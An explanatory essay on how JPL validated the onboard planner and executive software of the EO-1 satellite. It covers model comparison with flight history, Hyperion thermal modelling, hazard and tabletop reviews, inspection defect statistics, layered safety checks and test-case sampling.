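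However, recorded data does not change in response to new commands. If ASE closes a cover a minute earlier than the ground team did, the data will still show the cover open for that minute. Playback is therefore most useful when ASE issues nearly the same commands as the ground team. The team still needed simulators for unfamiliar sequences.

The engineers generated commands and telemetry, compared them with the real ones, and corrected the model several times before they matched. Engineers and operators also held a tabletop review of the models. Some errors still remained, and Tran and colleagues name incorrect models as the most common cause of the in-flight anomalies.

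### Habits that look like constraints

The comparison worked because EO-1 had more than three years of operating history by the time ASE took its first science images. But this history showed only how operators had used the satellite. They may have always done something the same way for reasons other than safety, and a planner that copies them will be limited to doing it that way too.

For example, EO-1 returned to a neutral position, pointing straight down with its wheels stopped, after every one or two images. This simplified planning but took a lot of time. JPL kept the practice when it automated operations in 2004. Chien and colleagues explain that the team aimed to automate the existing policies because that was the cheapest and least risky approach.

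In 2009 the team introduced a new version of the planning software that let EO-1 take up to four images in a row without returning to the neutral position. In a test on the same four weeks of requests, the old version scheduled an average of 130 images a week and the new one 217. The weekly count also rose in actual operations, from 91–115 images in January 2009 to 146–187 in September.

The new version also managed the instruments' heat better and chose downlinks more flexibly, so dropping the old habit explains only part of the gain. Still, the result suggests that the earlier model had excluded many acceptable plans. Excluding them reduces the number of images but does not endanger the satellite, which is a good reason to accept this kind of error at first. Chien and colleagues note that space operations discourage new kinds of sequence for safety reasons.

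### Limits that past operations never approached

A missing or inaccurate limit is more dangerous than an unnecessary one, and past sequences may contain no sign of it. The team encountered this problem when it prepared EO-1 to take four images in a row. It had data from thousands of images, but the satellite had always turned its instruments off after at most two, so nobody had measured how hot Hyperion became during a longer series.

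The 19-minute limit could not fully answer this question, because it applies to a single period of use. If Hyperion is on for 15 minutes, off for five and on for another 15, each period is within the limit, but the camera starts the second one warm. The flight rules also included maximum temperatures for Hyperion's two imaging modules. Such a rule is easy to write as a constraint,

temperature(t) ≤ maximum for every time t in the plan,

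but the planner can check it only if it can predict the temperature. Chien, Tran and colleagues (2009), in *Challenges in Representing and reasoning with spacecraft operations constraints*, describe three attempts to model it:

| Model | Predicted temperature | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cooling time | Jumps when the camera turns on and returns to normal a set time after it turns off | Very inaccurate when images are close together |
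| Variable cooling time | The same, but cooling takes longer if the camera was already warm | Inaccurate after many images in a row |
| Step by step | Rises a little in each time step with the camera on and falls in each step with it off | Needs much more computing |

The first two models treat heat as a non-depletable resource, like solar power. This is quick to calculate because the value changes only twice per activity. But one of Hyperion's modules cooled so slowly that its temperature depended on what the camera had done over several days. The team therefore chose the step-by-step model. If h is the rise per step and c the fall, then

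next temperature = current temperature + h if the camera is on, or − c if it is off.

Even this is an approximation, since the camera heats more slowly and cools faster when it is hot. But the planner only had to determine whether a set of images would exceed the temperature limit and how long the camera had to warm up before each one.

Past operations could not provide the data needed to refine the model, so the engineers ran a controlled experiment on the satellite. They switched Hyperion on and off as a series of four images would require, and did this three times.

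Power was another uncertainty. When the satellite takes more images, it uses more electricity and its solar panels can't follow the sun as easily. Chien and colleagues expected power to be sufficient even at 150 images a week, but they planned to monitor it as imaging increased. This was sensible, because the satellite took more than 150 images in some weeks that September.

### Modelling a spacecraft without a flight history

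The team for a new spacecraft has design documents, measurements from ground tests and the engineers who built it, but no past sequences to compare with the planner's and no telemetry from orbit to play back. The spacecraft's operations document and fault-monitor thresholds also rest on predictions that nobody has checked in space.

EO-1 was in this position when Sherwood and colleagues modelled it in 1998. Their lists of activities, resources and states omit Hyperion and the setting of wheel speeds, and give no limit on how long an instrument can stay on. They expected at most four images a day, or 28 a week, but by 2004 the satellite was taking about 100 a week. Some of these omissions may reflect the early stage of the project, but Sherwood and colleagues could not have found them by the comparison that JPL used later. They also report that a similar model for the Space Interferometry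 Mission took less than two days to write, which shows that the language is convenient but is little evidence that the model is accurate.

The developers of Deep Space One's planner also had to write a model before launch, within a large software project and on a compressed schedule. They regarded methods for acquiring and validating such knowledge as an open problem. *Knowledge Acquisition for the Onboard Planner of an Autonomous Spacecraft* (Smith, Rajan and Muscettola, 1997) treats this kind of work as a research subject.

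A team without a flight history can partly compensate by using the planner early. *Scheduling and Operations of the ECOSTRESS Mission* describes a scheduler for a heat-measuring instrument on the International Space Station, with constraints on visibility, lighting, onboard storage and radiation. Engineers used the scheduler before launch to analyse the mission and after launch to schedule real observations. Early use gives a team more time to notice implausible schedules, although the team can compare them only with its own expectations.

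A new mission could also have a ground team command the spacecraft for the first few months and compare the planner's sequences with theirs before handing over control. This would provide some of the evidence that EO-1's team had. But operators tend to be cautious with a new spacecraft, so few of their sequences would probably come close to its limits.

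## Model reviews and the hazard review

The comparison with past command sequences could reveal only errors that changed what CASPER did with past requests. People who knew EO-1 therefore also examined ASE in two kinds of review. In the tabletop review, engineers and operators went through the models together. In the hazard review, specialists in each part of the satellite worked out how ASE could damage the satellite and how to prevent this.

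### The tabletop review

The reviewers were EO-1 spacecraft engineers and operators who, according to Cichy and colleagues, could draw on more than three years of operations. They checked the latest versions of the CASPER and SCL models for incorrect parameters and assumptions.

The model reviewers expected at most five image collections before a downlink, and usually exactly five, because five filled the recorder. On a 45-gigabit recorder, that is about 9 gigabits per collection. Operators who had emptied the recorder many times could tell a modeller how much data to allow for each image, even though the documents were inconsistent.

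A reviewer can also notice when a statement differs from its intended meaning. Cichy and colleagues print a short piece of the CASPER model for calibrating Hyperion. In both the accompanying comment and the paper's text, the condition is that the camera's cover is open, but the constraint requires it to be "closed". The same mismatch appears in an earlier paper by Chien, Cichy and colleagues, *Validating the Autonomous Science Agent*. The constraint may be wrong, or the comment may be, since a dark calibration would presumably need a closed cover. The listing may also be a simplified illustration that never flew. The planner can satisfy either version without a conflict, so someone who knows the instrument has to settle the question.

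Reviewers can only do this if they understand the models. Chien, Sherwood and colleagues, in *Lessons Learned from Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment*, report that models are often more readable than code and represent the intent more directly, which made validation easier and helped more of the team understand the system. They also designed CASPER's language for spacecraft experts rather than planning experts. The claim about readability is the developers' own judgement, and they report no test of how well operators read the models.

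The reviewers also had to read two notations, because CASPER and SCL used separate models. The developers acknowledge that a single model would have been easier to validate. Long contact between the teams probably helped the reviewers. JPL staff spent extended periods at Goddard watching operations, and Goddard's staff learned in depth how the planning software worked. Reviewers need some knowledge of the planner to realise, for example, that it may move any activity whose time the model does not restrict.

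Tran and colleagues say the tabletop review came after the comparison with past sequences, while Cichy and colleagues say it came before. In the earlier paper, written before ASE flew, the team wrote that reviews "were conducted (or are planned)". The team probably held several reviews, since it extended the models each time ASE received a new kind of goal.

### The hazard review

The hazard review started from the satellite rather than the models. Experts on guidance and control, the solid state recorder, Hyperion, power and other subsystems studied a description of ASE and the commands it could issue. They then listed the ways ASE could harm the spacecraft. Chien later said they had listed over 80.

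For each hazard, the team considered safeguards at four levels: operations procedures, CASPER, SCL and the flight software. According to Tran and colleagues, the team implemented all the safeguards that took reasonable effort and scheduled them for testing. One safeguard per level for each of the 80 hazards would make 320 candidates. The published accounts do not include the number built.

They also do not mention ranking the hazards by probability or severity. The rule of reasonable effort avoids the need to estimate how often new software will fail, but it does not guarantee a minimum level of protection. A serious hazard could get only one safeguard if the other three were difficult to build, while a minor hazard could get all four.

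The developers published the safeguards for two of the hazards:

| Level | Instruments left on too long | Instruments exposed to the sun |
|---|---|---|
| Operations procedure | Find the turn-off command that follows each turn-on command, and check the time between them | Check the satellite's orientation whenever the instrument covers are open |
| CASPER | Plan every use as a turn-on and a turn-off within the maximum time | Plan turns only while the covers are closed |
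| SCL | Track how long the instrument has been on, and turn it off if the time is too long | Block the scripts for turns if the covers are open |
| Flight software | Shut the instrument down if it stays on too long | Put the satellite in a safe state if the covers are open and it points near the sun |

EO-1 already had its fault protection when the JPL team arrived, so for the flight software, the experts may have mostly identified existing safeguards rather than proposed new ones.

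### Instruments left on too long

Hyperion can stay on for at most 19 minutes, so if it turns on at 10:00, it must turn off by 10:19. If a draft plan leaves it on until 10:25, CASPER finds the conflict and changes the plan.

Suppose the plan correctly schedules the camera to turn off at 10:15, but the command has no effect. CASPER's constraint applies only to the plan, so it cannot turn the camera off. SCL's rule depends on how long the camera has actually been on, so SCL can issue another turn-off command. If ASE has stopped running, SCL cannot do this, and the flight software has to shut the camera down.

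The flight software can also protect the camera from a wrong number in the models. Tran and colleagues explain that it monitors Hyperion's temperature and begins a shutdown when the temperature exceeds the maximum. If a modeller wrongly entered a time limit of 29 minutes in both the CASPER and SCL models, both programs would allow 25 minutes of use. The temperature check could still stop the camera because it does not use the time limit.

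The operations procedure also works independently of the models, but it requires someone to see the commands. Operators could check them in advance while ASE ran on the ground. The safeguard became weaker once CASPER planned onboard, because operators could then check only the record afterwards, which helps them find an error but may be too late to protect the camera. JPL also automated a similar check for its ground tests.

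### Instruments exposed to the sun

The instruments are in danger when their covers are open and the satellite points near the sun. CASPER's constraint does not mention the sun:

if the satellite is turning, the covers are closed.

The covers protect the instruments during a turn. Between turns, open covers are safe because the instruments point at the Earth, as the published analysis briefly notes.

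The second part is an assumption about how EO-1 operates, and the constraint on turns does not guarantee it. Suppose a fault interrupts a turn and leaves the satellite facing away from the Earth. If it then opens its covers without turning, it does not violate this constraint, even if the sun is in front of the cameras. The operations procedure and the flight software check the satellite's orientation, so they do not depend on the assumption.

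The constraint is also stricter than necessary, because it forbids a turn with open covers even when the sun is behind the satellite or blocked by the Earth. But a more precise rule would require CASPER to predict the angle to the sun throughout each turn, and CASPER took its pointing directions from a table the ground team supplied. The simpler rule has little downside and is easy for a reviewer to check. The hazard review adds the reason for the rule, which a reviewer needs to judge whether the rule is sufficient.

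### Wrong statements and missing statements

The tabletop review is good at finding wrong statements. If the model contains a wrong limit, an operator who knows the correct one can point to the line and correct it.

A missing statement is harder to find this way because there is no line to correct. Suppose the modeller forgot the constraint that the covers must be closed during a turn. The description of a turn might still contain the correct duration, wheel setting and target direction, and a reviewer could approve each of these without thinking of the covers.

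The hazard review can find the same omission by starting from the hazard. An expert on the instruments knows that sunlight can damage them and considers which of ASE's commands could expose them to it, an obvious candidate being the command to turn the satellite. The team then looks for a safeguard in CASPER's model, finds none and adds the constraint. This works because the expert's list of hazards does not depend on what the modeller remembered to write.

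For the same reason, the list is useful after the review. JPL's validation report lists the properties that the ground tests had to verify, and one was that the model satisfied the safety constraints from this review. If the testers had taken their constraints only from the model, the tests would also have left out any constraint the model lacked.

The hazard review can also miss problems. It covers harm to the spacecraft, so it may not find an error that only loses images. It also depends on what the experts know and what the documents contain. In one case, a fault response in the flight software that could switch off the recorder was missing from the available documentation. The team found it only by reading the code after the response had caused a problem in flight. Experts may also miss a hazard that involves several subsystems if each considers mainly their own.

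Both reviews relied on people whose experience came from the same satellite and the same style of operation. For example, they had no direct knowledge of how hot Hyperion would become during four images in a row and could only reason about it.

### Constraints in combination

A reviewer can confirm that every constraint is correct and still miss a bad plan that satisfies all of them. Consider how the recorder sends its images to the ground and then erases them. Tran and colleagues describe a constraint that the downlink must finish successfully before ASE clears the recorder. Suppose a simplified model contains only this rule and two others:

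- A downlink requires a ground station in view.
- An image requires enough free space on the recorder.
- Clearing the recorder requires a successful downlink beforehand.

Each rule is sensible, and none contradicts another. But they permit the following plan, in which the times are invented:

| Time | Activity | Satisfies the rules? |
|---|---|---|
| 13:00–13:10 | Send all stored images to the ground | Yes, the station is in view |
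| 13:20 | Take a new image | Yes, there is enough space |
| 13:30 | Clear the recorder | Yes, a downlink has succeeded |

The satellite deletes the 13:20 image without sending it down. EO-1's usual operations avoided this because the recorder was almost always cleared immediately after a downlink. An operator may find this so natural that they read the third rule as if it included the word "immediately". The model needs another constraint, for example that no image may start between a downlink and the clearing of the recorder.

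This mistake loses data but does not harm the satellite. Overheating the Hyperion camera is more dangerous. Several uses in quick succession can each stay within the time limit but together make the camera too hot, and a reviewer who considers only single uses will approve the limit.

The number of combinations grows much faster than the number of statements. With 78 activities in one observation, there are

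78 × 77 ÷ 2 = 3,003 pairs

and 76,076 groups of three. Many of these activities do not affect each other, so an expert can ignore most combinations. But the expert has to decide which ones to ignore, and a plan usually contains several observations.

Reading complete plans, as operations staff did in the comparison with past sequences, helps because a plan shows the combined effect of many constraints. But the model permits many plans, and a bad combination may not appear in the ones staff read.

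### How many defects reviews find

The EO-1 papers do not report how many errors either review found. The closest measurements come from software inspection, a more formal kind of review in which a few colleagues read a document or program and record its defects.

JPL introduced inspections in 1987. In *An Analysis of Defect Densities Found During Software Inspections*, Kelly, Sherif and Hops analysed 203 inspections from five projects, held between February 1987 and April 1990. Nearly all the participants had taken a one-and-a-half-day course. They prepared alone, then met for at most two hours under a trained moderator, with checklists of what to look for. Managers did not attend, and JPL did not use the results to evaluate staff.

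An average inspection involved 5.2 people, covered 35.4 pages and took 27.7 hours of staff time in total. It found 4.2 major defects, or about one for every eight pages, and 13.0 minor ones. A major defect was one that would make the system fail in operation or prevent it from meeting a requirement.

Finding a defect took 1.1 staff hours on average, and fixing it took another half hour. A recent JPL project had needed 5 to 17 hours to fix each defect found in formal testing. Inspections therefore seem to take less staff time to remove defects, although the defects that reach testing may also be harder.

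The inspectors found more defects per page in early documents than in later ones. Kelly and colleagues fitted the formula

defects per page = 3.19 × e^(−0.61x),

where x is 1 for requirements, 2 for architectural design, 3 for detailed design and 4 for code. It gives these values:

| Material | Inspections | Defects per page, from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Software requirements | 23 | 1.73 |
| Architectural design | 15 | 0.94 |
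| Detailed design | 92 | 0.51 |
| Source code | 34 | 0.28 |

The difference between requirements and code was statistically significant. Requirements may contain more defects, and earlier inspections may have removed many problems before they reached the code, so the difference does not necessarily mean that inspectors are better at reading requirements.

The study also compared team inspections of code with audits by a single reviewer. The teams found about three times as many defects per page. The comparison is not entirely fair because the two groups read different programs. All the audited code was new, compared with only 41 per cent of the inspected code. If new code contains more defects, the teams' true advantage may be more than threefold.

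Kelly and colleagues also recommend larger inspection teams for requirements and architectural design because larger teams found more defects. This evidence is weaker because teams of seven or eight mostly inspected requirements, while smaller teams mostly inspected detailed designs. The type of document, rather than team size, may explain the difference.

Inspections that covered more pages found fewer defects per page, and JPL recommended a maximum of 40 pages per meeting. A team that reviews a whole spacecraft model in an afternoon should therefore expect to miss more defects than a team that divides the model into parts.

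Later NASA data give a lower yield of about 4.6 defects per inspection, compared with about 17 in the JPL study. Shull, Feldman and colleagues (2007), in *Full Life-Cycle Defect Management Assessment*, gathered records of 1,334 inspections from three groups, with 6,110 defects in total. The gap shows that one organisation's yield may be a poor predictor of another's. It does not show that the later inspectors were less careful, because the groups inspected different mixtures of material and classified defects differently.

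Neither study establishes how well reviewers find missing statements. JPL's inspectors marked each defect on a form as missing, wrong or extra, but JPL did not enter these labels in the database. Shull and colleagues propose separate categories for missing information, incorrect statements and statements that conflict with each other. But to fit older records into these categories, they counted defects in reliability, data usage and interfaces as missing information, assuming that such defects usually involve something missing. Their category for conflicting statements would also exclude the recorder example above, in which the rules are consistent but permit too much.

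### Applying these figures to a planning model

A declarative model is more like a requirements document than ordinary code, since both state what must be true, so the requirements figure is a plausible comparison. The 1998 model of EO-1 had about 700 lines, or about 18 pages at JPL's standard of 38 lines per page. The average JPL inspection would find about 9 defects in a document of that length, and the formula for requirements gives about 32. The flight model was more detailed, so it might have contained more defects.

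This is only a rough estimate. A line of a planning model can contain less text than a line of a document, but one wrong number in it can affect every plan. Clarity defects, which were among the most common at JPL, might also make up a smaller share of the defects in a formal language. If the tabletop review came after the comparison with past sequences, as Tran and colleagues describe, the team would already have corrected many errors.

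The EO-1 review may also have been less formal than an inspection. Under NASA's software engineering handbook, assurance staff check that a team follows the inspection procedure and collects the required data. The EO-1 accounts do not mention such a role, or a moderator, a checklist or a page limit. However, the reviewers had years of experience with the satellite, which inspectors of a new program usually lack.

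The most important missing figure is the proportion of errors that reviewers overlook. Kelly and colleagues counted the defects that inspectors found but could not know how many remained. Modelling errors appeared in flight after the review that Cichy and colleagues describe. They write that the reviewers' experience verified that the models contained no incorrect parameters or assumptions, but this is better understood as the aim of the review than as its result.

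Chien classes these reviews as informal methods, which depend on people and their knowledge. He considers this both a strength and a weakness, because experts notice problems that a program would not, but the effort becomes infeasible as systems grow more complex. A team could test how reliable its reviewers are by planting errors in a copy of the model, including deleted constraints, and counting how many the reviewers find.

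## Generated checks and layered enforcement of the same rules

Many of EO-1's operating constraints appear in both the CASPER model and the SCL model. CASPER applies them when it plans, and SCL checks them again just before it sends the commands. For certain types of constraint, JPL's engineers wrote the rule once, in the CASPER model, and generated the matching SCL check automatically. Both layers then enforce the same rule, so if it is wrong, protection has to come from parts of the satellite that do not depend on the model.

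### From a planner's constraint to an executive's check

Cichy and colleagues describe three kinds of translation:

| Constraint in the CASPER model | Generated SCL code |
|---|---|
| An activity uses some of a resource | Check that enough of the resource is available before the activity starts |
| An activity requires a state | A "verify" step that checks the state before the activity starts |
| One activity follows another after a set time | Run the first, wait, then run the second |

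The translation changes the meaning slightly, because CASPER requires a state to hold throughout an activity, while the verify step checks it only at the start. If a cover closes halfway through taking an image, the generated check has already passed, and SCL can detect the change only if one of its continuously running rules monitors the cover.

Generation also turns an ordering from a declarative statement into procedural code. In the CASPER model, the ordering is a relation between two times, both of which the planner can move, and in the script it is a short procedure. But engineers only have to read and maintain the declarative version.

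Chien and colleagues generated checks to make the software more reliable, and this does prevent copying mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that the two models share 200 constraints and an engineer who copies them by hand gets two wrong, leaving SCL with two wrong checks. A check that is too strict blocks valid activities, and someone will probably notice the missing images, but a check that is too loose has no effect until CASPER makes a mistake that SCL should have caught. A correct generator avoids both problems, and engineers can run it again whenever a constraint changes.

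SCL's model was more detailed than CASPER's, so only part of it could be generated. A more thorough solution is to give the planner and the executive a single model, as researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center did in their IDEA architecture. But Sherwood and colleagues (2004) point out that, unlike SCL, the part of IDEA that runs the plans performs no safety checks.

### The recorder's file limit

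EO-1's solid state recorder can hold at most 63 files. Cichy and colleagues print the CASPER activity that starts a recording, along with part of the generated script. The activity reserves a number of new files, n. The script adds n to the number already stored, f, and continues only if

1 ≤ f + n ≤ 63.

| Files stored | New files | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 3 | 63 | Recording starts |
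| 60 | 4 | 64 | SCL blocks the script |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | SCL blocks the script |
| 60 | 0 | 60 | Recording starts |

The lower bound is presumably meant to catch a request for no files, but it does so only when the recorder is empty. A reviewer might suggest checking n ≥ 1 instead.

CASPER should never produce a plan with 64 files, because its model has the same limit. SCL's check is useful when the satellite's actual state differs from CASPER's prediction. Suppose CASPER predicted 58 stored files and planned four more, for a total of 62. If the recorder actually contains 60, the total would be 64, so SCL blocks the recording. CASPER can also respond to the new count, but it takes about eight minutes to plan an observation, which may be too long.

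A late check can waste activities the satellite has already completed. Tran's *ASE EO-1 Demo* lists the steps for taking an image in order: the satellite sets its wheels, turns to the target, prepares the power for its cameras, starts the recording and takes the image. By the time SCL counts the files, the satellite has already turned. If SCL blocks the recording, the recorder doesn't enter record mode, so any later activity that requires this mode also fails. CASPER can avoid the wasted turn if it finds the problem while planning.

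### The Hyperion calibration listing

The other published example calibrates the Hyperion camera. It contains the disagreement about the camera's cover that a tabletop review would need to settle:

| Part of the listing | CASPER model | Generated SCL script |
|---|---|---|
| Comment on the cover | Open | Open |
| Condition on the cover | Must be "closed" | Verify "closed" |
| Condition on the recorder | Must be in record mode | Verify record mode, within 5 seconds |
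| Order | Stop the instrument a set time after it starts | Start, wait for the set time, stop |

The five-second limit also applies to the cover. It is unclear from the sources whether the comments or the code are right. "Closed" is plausible because Hyperion has calibration lamps that light the back of its closed cover, but the listing does not include the type of calibration.

If "closed" is right, both programs enforce the correct condition and only the comments need to change. If "open" is right, both programs are wrong in the same way:

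| Cover during calibration | CASPER | SCL | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Accepts the plan | Runs the script | The calibration data are useless |
| Open | Finds a conflict | Blocks the script | A correct calibration never takes place |

SCL's agreement with CASPER is no evidence that the condition is right, because SCL's check comes from CASPER's model. Suppose a second engineer had instead written the SCL check by hand from the operations documents and entered "open". SCL would then have blocked every calibration that CASPER planned, and the first test would have revealed the error.

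The difference can be large. If each engineer independently has a 5 per cent chance of getting a particular constraint wrong, the chance that both do is

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025,

or 1 in 400. With generation it remains 1 in 20. These figures are invented, and they exaggerate the benefit of a second engineer, because two people who read the same unclear document may make the same mistake. A second engineer also costs more and brings back the copying errors that generation prevents.

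Testing one layer against the other has the same weakness. JPL ran ground tests partly to confirm that CASPER's plans were consistent with SCL's constraints. For a generated check, such a test can expose a fault in the generator, but not a wrong constraint that the generator copied correctly.

The calibration error would lose data, but generation can also copy a dangerous error into both layers. If a modeller enters "open" instead of "closed" as the cover state for a turn, CASPER opens the covers before every turn and SCL verifies that they are open, so neither layer protects the instruments from the sun.

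### Fault protection outside the model

The flight software's fault protection can still catch this error and put the satellite in a safe state. The fault protection is older than ASE, so a wrong word in the CASPER model does not change it.

SCL repeats many of the checks in fault protection. Sherwood and colleagues report that before SCL sends a command, it checks that the battery has enough energy and that the command will not make the power supply's voltage drop too low. It also checks that other equipment is ready, for example that the communications system is in the right mode. This duplication is useful even if fault protection works perfectly, because SCL only has to withhold one command, while fault protection may switch off the science instruments and interrupt the mission.

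Fault protection is not completely independent of the model, however. JPL's modellers consulted the lists of fault monitors when they looked for constraints, so a wrong threshold in those lists could affect both. The layers also share measurements, so adding another layer does not protect against a faulty sensor if the new layer relies on the same sensor. SCL gets its data from the flight software's telemetry and passes changes on to CASPER. If a sensor wrongly reports an open cover as closed, SCL and CASPER both receive the wrong value, and fault protection may too.

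### The separate processor

Because ASE ran on the recorder's processor, the main processor could still control the satellite if ASE crashed or got stuck in a loop. ASE could affect the main processor only by sending it commands.

This separation helped engineers at JPL diagnose a problem in a ground test. They were testing a downlink of engineering data when the main processor reset itself, which had never happened during the mission. Because ASE ran on the other processor, it could only have caused the reset through its commands. The engineers compared these commands with the normal sequence and found them consistent. After more tests, they reproduced the reset using ground commands alone and concluded that the problem was in the testbed. The downlink then worked in flight.

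The recorder had less protection, because its own software shared a processor with ASE. JPL gave each program a priority for processor time:

| Priority | Program | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flight software | Keeps the recorder hardware safe |
| 2 | Flight software bridge | Has to keep up with the telemetry |
| 3 | Extraction of image data | Uses the recorder hardware |
| 4 | SCL | Has to respond within seconds |
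| 5 | CASPER | Can take tens of minutes |
| 6 | Image analysis | Has no firm deadline |

CASPER can therefore use all the spare processor time without holding up SCL or the recorder's software. But a low-priority program could still interfere in other ways, such as by overwriting another program's memory. During the early flight tests, the team limited this risk by resetting the recorder's processor after each test, which restarted it with its original software.

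### The command bridge

All of ASE's commands pass through the flight software bridge. According to Tran and colleagues, the bridge takes a specified set of messages from ASE and issues the corresponding flight software commands. If a command has no corresponding message, ASE should be unable to issue it, even if its model contains an error. However, a permitted command can still be dangerous if ASE issues it at the wrong time.

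The bridge also gives operators commands to start ASE, shut it down or switch it from "shadow" to "active" mode. In shadow mode, ASE presumably runs without controlling the satellite. Telemetry from the bridge confirms whether the command flow is on or off. Because commands have only one path, operators can stop ASE before they know whether the fault is in CASPER, SCL or the model.

But they can do this only during a radio contact, which came about every three hours. Tran and colleagues report that staff were in the control centre for only 12 hours a day. If ASE starts a dangerous turn just after a contact ends, the operators cannot intervene in time. The bridge is therefore more useful for preventing a repeat of the problem, and fault protection must handle the first occurrence.

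Switching ASE off does not always make the satellite safe. If operators block its commands halfway through an observation, the cameras may still be on and their covers open. The operators then have to send the remaining commands themselves or rely on fault protection.

### The cost of checking

SCL can check a command before sending it to see whether its requirements are met, immediately afterwards to see whether the flight software received it, and after a set time to see whether it had the expected effect. If a requirement is not met, SCL can usually delay the command, but not indefinitely, because other commands in the sequence depend on it. If a critical command fails, SCL may try again.

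These checks need current data. ASE received telemetry four times a second, but each subsystem produced a new packet only every one to eight seconds. If the recorder entered record mode at 10:00:00 and its next packet arrived at 10:00:07, a five-second check that SCL began at 10:00:01 would fail at 10:00:06 even though the recorder was in the correct mode.

Delays matter most for the cameras, since a typical image lasts only eight seconds. If SCL waits up to eight seconds for confirmation that a camera has started before timing the image, the recording can last twice as long as planned. The satellite also passes over roughly 7 km of ground each second, so starting the camera three seconds late shifts the start of the image by about 20 km.

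Sherwood and colleagues report that SCL originally had a much larger set of safety constraints and relied more on feedback from the satellite. Test runs and early flights showed that slow telemetry and the limited processor were delaying time-sensitive commands. The cameras started late and stayed on too long.

The team made the code faster and the model simpler. One cause of the delay was SCL's memory manager, which assigns memory to SCL as it runs. The team replaced this manager, which came from an earlier mission, with the one CASPER used. This sped up SCL without removing any protection.

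JPL reports that when the team simplified the model, it omitted several checks on time-critical commands because spacecraft data reached SCL at varying rates. Without these checks, SCL could no longer ensure that the commands were safe and issued them much as the original flight software would step through a sequence from the ground.

For these commands, the satellite still had CASPER's constraints and fault protection, but not the check between them. This matters most when the satellite's state changes after CASPER has made its plan. The result may be no worse than in traditional operation, where the satellite also follows a timed list, though one that the ground team has checked in advance. The accounts do not identify the omitted checks, so it is unclear whether the team lost any of the safeguards from the hazard review.

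Flight records also showed that the cameras received the command to start collecting data several seconds after ASE issued it, a delay that faster software could not remove. Ground tests had not revealed the delay because the testbeds had no real cameras. Further flights showed that it was consistent, so the team changed the SCL model to issue the command several seconds earlier, which works as long as the delay stays the same.

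The developers also simplified CASPER, which used all the available processor time when it planned, by replacing some ranges of time with fixed values. For example, a camera heater might need 30 to 60 seconds to warm up the camera, so they could always allow 60. CASPER then has fewer possibilities to search but may miss some acceptable plans. This saves processing time more safely than omitting a check in SCL, because it makes the rules stricter, while an omitted check may let a dangerous command through.

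## Testing the model when the cases cannot all be run

The comparison with past command sequences covered only requests the ground team had already handled, and the reviews covered only what the experts thought of. To see how ASE behaved in other situations, the team ran CASPER and SCL against a simulated satellite. Conventional flight software is easier to test because engineers can run each command sequence on a ground testbed before sending it up. CASPER creates new sequences in orbit, so the team could test only a sample of the situations it might meet.

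The team also had little time and money for testing because ASE was a demonstration. Cichy and colleagues explain that they therefore focused on safety rather than missed images.

### The number of possible cases

Each test case covered seven days of operations and had two groups of parameters. The 22 state parameters described the satellite when ASE took control, such as whether the instrument covers were open and how many files the recorder held. The 16 scenario parameters described the work and its surroundings, such as the number of targets, the length of an image and the start of an eclipse. Even with only two values for each parameter, one normal and one faulty, there are

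2^(22 + 16) = 2^38 ≈ 2.7 × 10^11 cases.

At two hours per run, one computer would need more than 60 million years to run every case. Cichy and colleagues give a lower count of 2^36, or over 68 billion, which would still take about 16 million years. Their list has the same 22 state parameters but only 14 scenario parameters, because it has no separate entries for when a target comes into view and how long it stays there. Testing just the 16 scenario parameters in the larger count would still mean 65,536 cases, or 15 years of computing.

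The team had two months for testing and spent two-thirds of that time evaluating results and running regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to check that a change has not broken anything. JPL estimated that the remaining third allowed about 2,400 runs. This implies about ten computers working day and night, each completing 240 runs in roughly 480 hours. The team could therefore run about one in every 115 million cases.

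### Choosing the cases

The team started with a baseline scenario from the model reviews. It consisted of five images, each with the usual wheel settings and turns, followed by a downlink and a command to clear the recorder. The engineers knew what ASE should do at each step, so they could easily trace the cause of any odd result.

They then varied the parameters around this baseline. Each had a nominal value, a range of unusual but acceptable values, and extreme values that represented failures. They tested the nominal value, the two edges of the acceptable range, and the minimum and maximum. For the length of an image, these values are 0, 3, 8, 13 and 60 seconds, based on the ranges in Cichy and colleagues' paper.

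If only one parameter changes at a time, each of the 38 parameters adds four cases to the baseline:

4 × 38 + 1 = 153 cases.

When one of these cases fails, the changed parameter must be involved. The true number is probably a little lower, because some parameters have fewer than five possible values. A cover, for example, is either open or closed.

Changing one parameter at a time can miss problems that need two unusual values, such as a long image and a nearly full recorder. There are 38 × 37 ÷ 2 = 703 pairs of parameters, and each pair has 5 × 5 = 25 combinations of values:

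703 × 25 = 17,575 combinations.

Giving each combination its own test would take about seven times the available runs. But every test case sets all 38 parameters, so it includes 703 of these combinations. In theory, 25 cases (17,575 ÷ 703) could cover them all, but more are usually needed because some combinations repeat. JPL planned to use an established method to cover them in fewer than 100 cases. Cichy and colleagues do not include pairs among the test sets they describe, so it is unclear whether the team did this.

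All but one of the cases above contain an unusual value, so they are weak evidence that ASE works in an ordinary week. The team therefore also drew values at random from normal distributions, or bell curves, centred on the nominal values. It set the spread so that about 95 per cent of the draws would fall within the acceptable range. For an image, this means a standard deviation of 2.5 seconds and a length that is usually between 3 and 13 seconds. If all 16 scenario parameters vary independently in this way, the chance that a case contains no extreme value is

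0.95^16 ≈ 0.44.

More than half of these "nominal" cases would therefore contain at least one extreme value. The team also shifted the distributions to create sets with more unusual values.

Finally, the team introduced unexpected events during the run. The simulator could return a slightly different result from the one ASE expected, such as a recording that filled more of the recorder. It could also change any parameter at any time, even without a command from ASE. For example, closing a cover halfway through an image would test how ASE responds to a fault. JPL's report describes further cases, based on the faults in the team's safety analysis, as still in development.

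### Testbeds and release thresholds

The team had many ordinary computers but few that resembled the satellite. Before it released a new version of ASE for flight, the version had to complete a minimum period of simulated operations on each type of testbed without an identified failure:

| Testbed | Number | Similarity to the satellite | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux and Solaris workstations | 12 | Low: different operating system and processor | 1 year |
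| Single-board computers | 9 or 10 | Moderate: same operating system | 1 month |
| Flight testbeds | 4 | Moderate to high: three ran EO-1's flight software | 1 week |

The workstations could run a seven-day case in two hours. They were useful for finding errors in the models, but many faults in the code depended on the satellite's own operating system, processor and timing. The other testbeds could reproduce more of these conditions but ran in real time. The thresholds amount to about 52 seven-day cases on the workstations, four on the single-board computers and one on the flight testbeds.

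In the first six months of validation, the team's automated test program simulated more than six years of operations. That equals about 310 week-long cases, far fewer than JPL's estimated capacity of 2,400 runs.

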